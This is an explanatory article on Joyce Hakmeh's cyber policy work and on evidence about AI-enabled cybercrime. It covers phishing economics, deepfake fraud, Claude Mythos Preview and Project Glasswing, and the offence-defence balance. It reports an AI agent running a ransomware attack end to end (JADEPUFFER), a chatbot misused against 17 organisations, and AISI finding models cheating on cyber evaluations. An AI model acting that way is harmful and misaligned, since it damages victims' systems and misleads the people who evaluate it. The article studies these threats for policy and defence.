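# Joyce Hakmeh on AI-enabled cybercrime and AI-driven security risks

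## Who is Joyce Hakmeh, and what has she said about AI and cybercrime?

Joyce Hakmeh is a specialist in international cyber policy, which covers the laws, treaties and public institutions that deal with computer security and online crime. She is an Associate Fellow at Chatham House (the Royal Institute of International Affairs), a London policy institute, and was deputy director of its International Security Programme from 2022 to 2025. Most of her published work is about cybercrime in general, and she has written about artificial intelligence (AI) only recently and briefly. Her most direct statement on the subject is in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* (November 2026), where she wrote that AI "has lowered the barrier to entry" (the skill, money and time a person needs to commit a given crime) but that most attacks still exploit old weaknesses.

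### Career

Hakmeh came to cyber policy with a master's degree in international law from SOAS, University of London, and experience in aid work, including at the United Nations Development Programme and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. She joined Chatham House in 2016, according to her official biography there, *Joyce Hakmeh*. An older profile, EU Cyber Direct's *Joyce Hakmeh*, lists her as a Senior Research Fellow already leading the institute's work on cyber policy. As deputy director she set the security programme's strategic direction and ran its cyber and technology portfolio. She also edited the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, an academic journal published by Taylor & Francis.

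Much of this work was diplomacy or close to it. Hakmeh led Chatham House's contributions to the UN's Open-Ended Working Group on ICT Security, where governments discuss the security of information and communication technology, and to the negotiations that produced the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Her team supplied research, held side events and gave negotiators direct support. She also convened and chaired a UK–China dialogue on cyber and technology issues. It used a "Track 1.5" format, in which officials and outside experts meet informally and can try out positions without committing either government to them.

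She also regularly designs crisis simulations for senior policymakers, brings civil society groups into UN cyber talks and develops strategies against cybercrime, according to a Chatham House author note for a publication she wrote with the researcher Amrit Swali and the former British diplomat Robert Collett. After her time as deputy director, she became Senior Associate for cyber and tech policy at Oxford Information Labs (OXIL), which describes the appointment as continuing a "longstanding partnership". She holds that post alongside her Chatham House fellowship, and her Tech Policy Press contributor page lists both.

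### What counts as cybercrime

Governments do not agree on which acts count as cybercrime. Hakmeh and Saunders (2024), in *The Strategic Approach to Countering Cybercrime (SACC) framework*, divide it into two categories. Cyber-dependent crime requires computers and networks. The standard example is ransomware, in which criminals break into an organisation's systems, lock its data with malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer) and demand payment to unlock it. Cyber-enabled crime covers older crimes that computers and networks make easier or larger. Fraud existed long before the internet, for example, but a fraudster with an email account can reach thousands of people in a day. Chatham House's *What is the UN cybercrime treaty and why does it matter?* (2023) makes the same division and lists online banking scams, identity theft and online child sexual exploitation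 as examples of cyber-enabled crime.

Most criminal uses of AI fit easily into these categories. Deepfake fraud, in which a criminal uses AI-made audio, video or images to impersonate a real person and obtain money, is cyber-enabled because the crime is fraud and the deepfake is the means. AI-assisted malware is cyber-dependent.

Phishing is harder to classify. A phishing message impersonates a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access, and generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images, audio or video on request) can write one in fluent prose. The crime is cyber-enabled fraud if the message aims to trick the reader into making a payment, but the same message is the first step in a cyber-dependent crime if it seeks a password that lets the sender into a company network to plant ransomware. A single incident can therefore fall under both headings, and statistics that treat "AI-enabled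 cybercrime" as one category may combine rather different acts. The distinction also matters for claims about the barrier to entry, because would-be fraudsters and would-be malware authors lack different skills.

Maras (2026) sets out a more detailed scheme in *AI crime*, an article for the UN's crime and justice research institute. She takes three categories from the criminologist David Wall. Crimes against the machine are attacks on data, systems and networks, and she includes AI-assisted hacking and malware among them. Crimes using the machine are computer-related offences such as fraud, and crimes in the machine are content offences. She adds a fourth category, crimes by the machine, which the AI itself commits. Hakmeh's two categories sort crimes by how much they depend on technology and don't specify who or what the offender is.

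For Hakmeh, the definition has practical consequences. Hakmeh and Saunders point out that some countries also count content offences as cyber-enabled crime, including insulting religion, threatening public morals and publishing fake news. Several of those countries have passed vaguely worded laws that authorities often use to censor speech and prosecute a broad range of online conduct. A loosely drafted law against deepfakes would carry the same danger.

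### Cybercrime as a task for government

The 2024 paper explains Hakmeh's general approach most fully. She and Jamie Saunders start from the view that cybercrime is now a matter of national security, not only of financial loss. They cite the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator; the attacks that led Costa Rica to declare a state of emergency in 2022; and a June 2024 attack on a supplier to London hospitals that forced the hospitals to cancel operations.

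They also cite an estimate that online crime cost the world $8.44 trillion in 2022 and a projection of $13.82 trillion for 2028. Both figures warrant caution, because the first is about a twelfth of world economic output and such totals depend heavily on what the estimator counts as a cost. The hospital and pipeline cases are enough evidence of the harm without these totals.

Hakmeh and Saunders argue that cybercrime calls for a national strategy, although other crimes are mostly left to the police. They concede that one could make the case for a strategic approach to any crime, but say cybercrime does not fit the "crime triangle" of offender, victim and location that much policing relies on. A burglar, the burgled house and the police are all in the same town. But a ransomware group can attack many victims at once from a distance, often across several jurisdictions, and the police force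 that receives the complaint may have no power over the suspect.

A second difficulty is that in the first hours of an attack, nobody can easily tell whether a criminal gang or a foreign state is behind it, and the two sometimes work together. If crimes go to the police and state attacks go to the intelligence services, the response has to begin before anyone knows which kind of attack it is. This is the reason for the stress on coordination between ministries, agencies, companies and foreign partners.

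The framework itself is a list of questions for governments, arranged in five stages:

1. Strategy development: what are the risks to this country, what are its priorities, and who is accountable for acting on them?
2. Enablers: do the laws, agency mandates and funding arrangements exist?
3. Operational capability: are there enough trained people, forensic tools and prevention measures, and do agencies and companies work together?
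4. Tasking and prioritisation: who decides which cases to pursue, and on what intelligence?
5. Evaluation: has the harm actually fallen?

Hakmeh and Saunders say the questions have no right answers. The most useful ones are those a government cannot answer. If officials have no clear reply when asked for their national cybercrime priorities, perhaps nobody has analysed the harm, or ministries disagree about which crimes are most urgent. Countries with limited resources often spend on equipment and neglect the other stages, so the spending is only partly effective. A forensic laboratory, for example, is of little use to investigators who have no legal power to obtain evidence from abroad.

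The third stage includes digital forensics and malware analysis, and Hakmeh and Saunders see the shortage of people with these skills as a serious obstacle even in rich countries. They also argue that prevention that works at scale can give a much greater return than investigating crimes after the fact, though both deter. Public bodies commonly set this year's spending by adjusting last year's, which Hakmeh and Saunders think is poorly suited to a fast-changing threat. They want governments to review regularly how much priority cybercrime gets relative to other crimes. Their argument predates the AI models of 2026 but applies to them with more force, because a budget based on an earlier year's spending also reflects what criminals were thought capable of that year.

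It is harder to say how well the framework works. The project team tried it in a simulation exercise in Singapore with INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and practitioners from Southeast Asian states. The Oceania Cyber Security Centre then used it in a February 2024 assessment of Fiji's cyber maturity, and Hakmeh and Saunders say it improved data collection and widened the scope of the inquiry. This is evidence that the framework's questions help assessors gather information, but not that countries using it end up with less cybercrime. The paper's own standard for success is a fall in the damage cybercrime does.

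### The record on AI

None of the framework's questions mentions AI. The subject appears later, and a good part of what Chatham House has published on it cannot be credited to Hakmeh personally. In order of date, the relevant items are these:

- February 2024: Hakmeh was a guest on Chatham House's *Independent Thinking* (2024), the institute's weekly podcast, with Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, among others. The topic was the UN cybercrime treaty, with no mention of AI in the episode's description.
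- July 2024: in the framework paper, Hakmeh and Saunders warned that advanced tools such as spyware and ransomware-as-a-service (ransomware that its makers rent out to other criminals) were readily available on commercial and criminal markets. They did not name AI as part of that trend.
- October 2025: Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) gave AI one sentence, on the growing use of AI-enabled tools to scout targets and break into them. Its main theme was national resilience.
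- June 2026: AI was the whole subject of Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), on what middle powers can do when the most capable cyber models are in American hands and few outsiders have access. Middle powers are states with real influence that lack the AI capabilities of the United States or China.
- November 2026: Hakmeh wrote that attacks on Europe were becoming more frequent and more damaging, that AI had lowered the barrier to entry, and that most attacks nevertheless relied on familiar weaknesses.

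Chatham House takes no institutional positions, and the comments of October 2025 and June 2026 express only their writers' views. The October comment in particular is close to Hakmeh's approach, but that does not show she wrote it. That leaves one short statement under her name, which is too little to support a theory of AI and crime.

It fits with her earlier work. The worry in 2024 was that a market in ready-made tools let people carry out attacks they could not have built themselves. AI raises the same worry, because someone who once needed to rent ransomware or hire a programmer may now get some of that help from a model. On this reading, AI strengthens a trend that Hakmeh had described before she wrote about AI, which may be why she gives AI so little space of its own.

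The two halves of the November statement can also both be true, because the first is about who can attack and the second is about how attackers get in. A newcomer who uses AI to write a convincing phishing message can get in through a reused password and a hurried employee, without needing an undiscovered software flaw. There could be many more attackers, working much faster, while the weaknesses they exploit might hardly change. If so, the defences that worked before AI keep most of their value. The comment's title makes this point, saying that many of the solutions "are long known".

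"Most" allows for exceptions, though, and Chatham House's June comment is largely about them. It deals with models that can find zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Installing updates doesn't help against such a flaw until an update exists. The two comments do not contradict each other, since the June one also describes existing networks as full of holes and many systems as badly in need of updating. But the June comment would draw a government's attention more towards access to the newest models, and the other more towards long-neglected maintenance.

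## Does AI make cybercrime easier to commit?

The barrier to entry has fallen mainly because of commercial cyber intrusion tools, according to an account of the threat to Britain that Chatham House published in October 2025. These tools are spyware and remote access software that developers make for governments or companies and that increasingly reach the open market. The writer also described AI as an aid to scouting targets and breaking in, and claimed that these tools, AI and the rapid evolution of ransomware together give more people the means to attack and make attacks faster and larger.

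That account doesn't separate AI's share from the rest. The writer drew on the annual review of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had classed nearly half of the incidents it handled in the past year as nationally significant, a record, but that count doesn't show how many of them AI made possible. In November 2026, by contrast, Hakmeh credited AI itself with lowering the barrier.

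The NCSC had made a more testable claim in January 2024, according to the news site Rappler. It forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and that opportunistic hackers without the skills for higher-level attacks would gain the most capability. Whether that happened depends partly on the crime, because AI helps with some stages of each crime but very little with others.

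### Phishing

The case that AI makes cybercrime easier to commit looks strongest for online scams. According to *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), criminals no longer need language, design or programming skills, because a chatbot can supply the text, the images and a professional-looking web page. Interpol's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, also thinks chatbots and automated phishing services let people with limited technical expertise run these scams, as Digital Watch reports in *Interpol warns AI is increasing scale and accessibility of cybercrime*.

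AI also makes it easier to research targets before writing to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who asked models to map the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, so that they could write to people with access to money or sensitive data. Such mapping used to take a lot of manual work.

The later stages have changed less. The sender still needs accounts and servers that email providers haven't blocked. AI may help a little with delivery, since defenders often catch bulk phishing by its repeated wording and a model can word every message differently. Somebody still has to turn a stolen password or a payment into money that the police can't easily trace. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, counts cashing out among the "boring" logistical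 tasks that stop many criminal businesses from growing.

A lower cost per target can matter even if nearly everyone ignores the message, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 tailored messages and one recipient in 2,000 falls for it, making five victims. Each loses $1,500, and the money launderers keep a third, so the gang receives $5,000 in total. Servers, fake web pages and bank accounts cost $2,000 whether a person or a model writes the messages. Researching and writing each message costs about $1 in paid time for a person, or 5 cents with a model. The gang would therefore lose about $7,000 using people and make $2,500 using a model.

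| Illustrative campaign | Written by hand | Written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research and writing | $10,000 | $500 |
| Servers, web pages, accounts | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Received from five victims | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Result | $7,000 loss | $2,500 profit |

Excluding fixed costs, the campaign breaks even when the success rate equals the cost per message divided by the takings per victim. That is one victim in 1,000 messages when they are written by hand, and one in 20,000 with AI. AI lowers the break-even rate only for tailored messages, because generic spam cost almost nothing to send long before chatbots. If banks froze half of the payments, the gang's receipts would drop to $2,500 and the profit would vanish, and better-written messages would not recover the frozen payments.

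### Deepfake fraud

In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several senior colleagues. They asked for a series of confidential payments, and the worker sent $25 million. AI had fabricated their faces and voices, as Allison recounts in *AI-driven cybercrime*.

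Fraudsters have long impersonated executives by email, but staging a live meeting with several familiar colleagues would have been close to impossible without AI. The rest was ordinary fraud. The criminals had to find an employee who could release large sums, know which colleagues that employee would trust, and have somewhere to send $25 million before anyone raised the alarm. With that much money at stake, it could be worth spending weeks on one target, so the economics are nearly the reverse of the phishing example.

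There is little sign that this kind of fraud has spread to small-time criminals. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members were keenly interested in deepfakes for commercial fraud but mostly discussed news reports about them. They think this fraud is the work of more professional operations. They did find people using AI in romance scams and to sell sexual content under false identities, with AI images to pass identity checks and cloned voices to win trust. One seller described paying for a computer and software, cloning a voice in real time and, in a few cases, holding a live deepfake video call. That takes money and persistence, and other members warned that nearly everyone who tried to copy such schemes would fail. Some members also thought customers had become so wary of chatbots that contact with a real person was now worth more.

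### Malware

AI makes it easier to write and correct malware, but it is less clear that difficulty with coding was what kept people out of cybercrime. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, explains that ransomware groups already divide the work among criminals who break into networks and sell the access, others who write the malware, and others who steal the data. A newcomer can rent most of these services. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and security, links the recent growth in new ransomware groups to "white label" services, which supply the infrastructure and let customers attack under their own name.

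FunkSec is the best example of AI replacing skill. According to the Global Initiative, the group had apparently limited technical ability but briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware actor in 2024. The security firm Check Point found that AI had generated much of the group's code. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that someone had used its Claude chatbot to scout targets, write code and steal credentials in attacks on 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and government agencies, according to SC Media UK. A ransomware crew must also choose victims who can pay, persuade them to do so and launder the proceeds, and better code helps little with those tasks.

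### Evidence from underground forums

Cases like FunkSec show what a few groups have done. Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde used CrimeBB to find out whether AI has made a difference to ordinary cybercriminals. CrimeBB is a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark web forums, covering more than 15 years.

They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a chatbot to write software from plain-language requests) and found 808,526 discussion threads. They then removed threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895. The most recent data are from 10 December 2025.

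The team then used software to sort the threads by subject. It found 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and those 11 never had more than 100 threads in a month. That figure is probably too low, because when the researchers checked the method against six forum boards devoted to AI, it failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic.

Most of the conclusions therefore come from people reading the threads. Two researchers analysed 3,203 threads: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as relevant to vibe coding or hacking. One of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model had also labelled 106 threads as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier, but its detailed labels were almost always wrong, so the team did not rely on them.

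Hughes and colleagues found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Forum members who got good results from coding assistants mostly knew how to program already, and often used them in legal jobs or hobby projects. Beginners had trouble spotting the model's mistakes and were usually better off with a ready-made script. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new software flaw, and almost no discussion of using AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) to run a criminal business. AI had made more progress in high-volume, low-profit schemes, such as filling websites with machine-written articles to earn advertising money, running social media bots and some romance scams.

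"Dark AI" products, chatbots advertised as free of safety restrictions, attracted a lot of excitement but very few reports of success. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. From late 2024, forum members also complained that ways around mainstream chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) reports similar findings from a separate set of more than 160 forum conversations, which were mostly about mainstream tools and contained little sign of successful custom-made ones.

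This is close to the opposite of what the NCSC had forecast for less skilled criminals over nearly the same period. It fits Chatham House's October account better. If ready-made tools had already made cybercrime easier to commit, AI had less room to make it easier still. The same reasoning applies to commercial spyware and free forum scripts, though the spyware is far more sophisticated. Hughes and colleagues do see another way AI could increase the number of criminals. Forum members grew more worried during 2025 about losing programming work to AI, and layoffs could push people who already have the skills into crime.

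The study acknowledges that anyone can join these forums, so they reveal little about closed groups or about people who find a profitable method and keep quiet. It argues that a real breakthrough would still have produced a visible trade in tools and tutorials. That argument is good for most criminal innovations but weaker for AI. The study describes requests for automated bots that led to no such trade, because mainstream companies' agents could already do much of the job and other members recommended those instead.

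### Profit as the limit

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that criminals innovate when their income is under threat and otherwise stay with what works. This is a reason to expect slow change even as AI models improve. Ransomware became a major industry in the late 2010s using techniques that banking malware had relied on for nearly a decade. The new elements were commercial. Gangs targeted organisations instead of individuals, specialised, built recognisable brands and took payment in cryptocurrency.

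On this view, ransomware groups aren't held back by a lack of access to victims. The group Cl0p used a single flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit to take data from over a thousand victims at once, and it appeared to struggle to handle so many. Groups like this would therefore gain little from a large new supply of software flaws found by models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Leaked chats from another group, BlackBasta, show members using ChatGPT for the routine work of phishing, debugging and checking stolen email addresses.

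Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter more after the break-in. Gangs steal whole databases but lack the time or the English to search them for damaging material. One group, FulcrumSec, has already used a language model to find leverage in stolen files during a negotiation.

The argument is persuasive for established gangs but less so for newcomers, who have no profitable routine to protect. Lyne and MacColl also describe the supply of potential victims as effectively unlimited. If they are right, newcomers can find targets without displacing anyone. But in advertising schemes and romance scams, Hughes and colleagues saw AI helping to crowd the market and earnings per attempt falling. The effect of a lower barrier to entry may therefore depend on whether a particular crime is short of victims.

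### Two cases from 2026

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit (working attack code for a zero-day vulnerability) that it believed criminals had built with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular system administration tool, though the attacker needed a valid username and password first. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting, tutorial-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

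The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered it. Google describes them as "prominent" actors working in partnership, so they were not beginners.

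The second case is more directly relevant to how much skill an attacker needs. In *JADEPUFFER*, a report for the security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) describes what the company considers the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from end to end. The agent got in through a known flaw in an exposed server, collected passwords and moved on to its real target, a separate production database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and destroyed further databases. It issued more than 600 pieces of code during the operation. After one failed login, it produced a working correction in 31 seconds, which Clark considers too fast for a human operator.

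Clark concludes that running ransomware no longer takes skill, only the money to run an agent. Lyne and MacColl disagree, and maintain that a human selected the target, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage. Clark's evidence is consistent with considerable human preparation, because Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and doesn't know where it got the database password. But the agent corrected its mistakes so quickly that a human probably wasn't closely controlling it during the break-in. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's briefing *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes the agent as autonomous "after initial deployment", which seems about right.

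The attack was badly botched as extortion. The agent never saved or sent the key that would unlock the data, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note matched an example from Bitcoin's technical documentation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists both among the operation's flaws. However, Clark found that the address also belongs to an active wallet and could not rule out that the attacker controlled it. The victim still lost the data. AI may have lowered the barrier to causing serious damage more than the barrier to making money from it.

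Neither case overturns the forum study. Its data end five months before Google's report and almost seven before Clark's, and it allowed for the possibility of a major innovation in 2026. The Google case does mean that the study's finding about new software flaws no longer describes criminals in general. But dates explain only part of the difference, because FunkSec and the attacks on 17 organisations fall within the study's period. So does Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which reported in November 2025 that attackers were using new AI-enabled malware in live operations. A few capable groups can do all this while most forum members keep using old scripts.

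The later evidence still points mostly to people who were already skilled criminals. Lawfare also describes FortiBleed, an AI-driven hacking campaign linked to two established ransomware groups, INC and Lynx. JADEPUFFER could be the work of a novice, but nobody has publicly identified the operator. The total number of ransomware cases doesn't yet suggest a large influx of newcomers either. The technology site Okoone reports that the security firm NCC Group recorded 894 cases in July 2026, the highest monthly figure of the year to that point but 19% below the record of 1,099 in February 2025. However, such counts probably miss most failed attempts, many of which would be by beginners.

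## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

AI helps both sides find software flaws faster, and on present evidence the organisations that lose most are those that are slow to repair them. The offence-defence balance describes whether the same effort gains more for attackers or for defenders. In *Tipping the Scales*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) notes that this balance depends on who is attacking whom. A gang that cannot breach a large bank may easily breach a small clinic, so AI could improve the bank's position while worsening the clinic's.

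### A race between attack and repair

An attacker must find a software flaw and write code that uses it to break in. Defenders have more to do. They must find the flaw, confirm that it is real and write a fix, and then every organisation that runs the software must install it.

The illustrative timetable below uses invented figures and counts days from when a company releases a program with a hidden flaw. In this example, AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding the flaw and the attacker ten times faster at writing the exploit. It doesn't change the 14 days the developer needs to write a repair, or the time customers take to install it (5 days for a quick organisation, 60 for a slow one).

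| Illustrative timetable | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finds the flaw | Day 100 | Day 10 |
| Repair becomes available | Day 114 | Day 24 |
| Attacker finds the flaw | Day 120 | Day 12 |
| Attacker has a working exploit | Day 150 | Day 15 |
| Quick organisation installs the repair | Day 119 | Day 29 |
| Slow organisation installs the repair | Day 174 | Day 84 |
| Quick organisation's exposure | None | 14 days |
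| Slow organisation's exposure | 24 days | 69 days |

The developer still finds the flaw first, but both customers are worse off, because the steps that AI did not speed up now take most of the time. If AI also cut the time needed to write the repair to 2 days, the quick organisation's exposure would fall to 2 days, but the slow one would still be exposed for 57 days.

The example assumes that an attacker finds the same flaw, which often doesn't happen, but a published repair shows attackers where to look. The table leaves out the best outcome for defenders, in which a developer uses AI to find the flaw before releasing the program and nobody is exposed.

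### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Most of the recent argument is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the model, working on its own, had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* that one flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

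Anthropic worried most about what the model could do after finding a flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete attack. This ability was a main reason Anthropic did not release the model to the public.

Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access so they can secure important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power,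 water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need such tools.

### What independent tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of the model before Anthropic announced this expansion. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first results. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025.

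AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

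These networks were easier targets than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, faced no human defenders or defensive software, and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test therefore leaves a large gap in the evidence about banks or power companies, but it gives small firms with nobody monitoring their networks more reason for concern.

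*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most useful attempt to put the public evidence together. The group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well models write exploits. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

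The software library curl is a hard test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which still saves people a good deal of work.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier is more dismissive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check its figures. Epoch AI's review partly supports him on finding flaws, but it does not support the broader idea that the model was merely hype, because tests that Anthropic did not run show the jump in exploit writing.

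### Repairs have not kept up

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairing them was much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The maintainers had repaired 75 of them. A repair took two weeks on average. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

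Anthropic pointed out that it was early in the 90 days that developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some repairs. But five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found from Anthropic's records that developers had still fixed only 202 of the findings, or 0.8%, and that only 9.8% had reached a maintainer. The total includes minor and unconfirmed flaws, so this doesn't mean that 99% of the dangerous ones were still open, but it does show how much work remains after a model finds a flaw.

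Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used a less powerful public Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic. In a two-week exercise with several models, AISI also found and fixed a weakness in its own cloud system that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

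Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, said in November that by the autumn large software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, as Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. These fixes help defenders only if customers install the updates, and organisations that already struggled to keep up now have many more fixes to apply. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that finding flaws had never been the problem: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don’t fix."

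### AI cyber capability in late 2026

AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. However, AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may reflect shortcuts more than the skill being tested.

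Limiting the best models to selected users gives defenders a head start, but probably a short one. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it from a criminal. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. However, AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. A joint British and American assessment also found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was behind the leading American models.

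British officials have become more alarmed. The NCSC's annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but unlikely to change what attackers want. Horne expected an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, mainly because AI can find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. Officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. In December the agency published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

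### Why the balance may hold

In the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, which predates Mythos Preview, former NCSC head Ciaran Martin offers a theory of why cyberattacks have done so much damage without causing a catastrophe. Part of his explanation is that people seldom entrust human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled a huge number of flights, but every plane in the air landed safely because pilots and controllers had other ways to work. Trains should likewise stop if railway signals fail. Healthcare is the exception, and Martin cites an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

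Martin also argues that the same tools serve both sides. Criminals scan the internet for unpatched systems, and defenders run the same scans to warn the owners. Attackers often win, but they have never had an overall advantage, and he sees no automatic reason why AI should give them one, provided that security companies and government agencies keep pace with those who misuse it. Glasswing is a fairly good example, since defenders got the stronger model first.

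Martin is much less confident about access to the most destructive tools. Until now, major operations have taken skilled people and years of preparation, so only a few states could mount them, and those states weigh the likely response. China could probably do serious harm to American infrastructure, but the American assessment he cites is that it is unlikely to try except in a grave confrontation, such as one over Taiwan. AI and the trade in intrusion tools could give similar power to groups that don't weigh the response. He calls this the "most worrying and fraying part" of the equilibrium.

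### How AI could favour attackers

Similarly, Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance, because it can watch far more activity than people can and respond as fast as an automated attack. He then describes three developments that could reverse this, and says he gives them more space because of their consequences, not because the evidence for them is stronger.

The cost of running the best models is one factor that can favor attackers. Ordinary security software costs little more to run on a thousand machines than on one, but an advanced model gets better results the longer it runs, and each hour adds to the bill. A defender has to pay to protect the whole network, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising part of it.

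AISI's tests give this argument some support. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. At the price Anthropic set for Glasswing participants, each attempt would cost at most $12,500. The model succeeded in six of ten attempts, so each takeover of The Last Ones would cost no more than about $21,000, which a gang with one rich target could afford. But defenders can share costs, which attackers mostly can't. Once somebody finds and fixes a flaw in a widely used program, all its users can benefit. The cost problem is therefore likely to be worst for things only one organisation has, such as its passwords, settings and in-house software, because nobody else will check them.

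Withers's second concern is that AI could automate an entire cyberattack, from choosing targets to causing the damage. Break-ins happen quickly, but major operations can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Full automation would remove much of that delay. The AI system could also work inside a secure network without regular instructions from outside, leaving defenders fewer messages to intercept.

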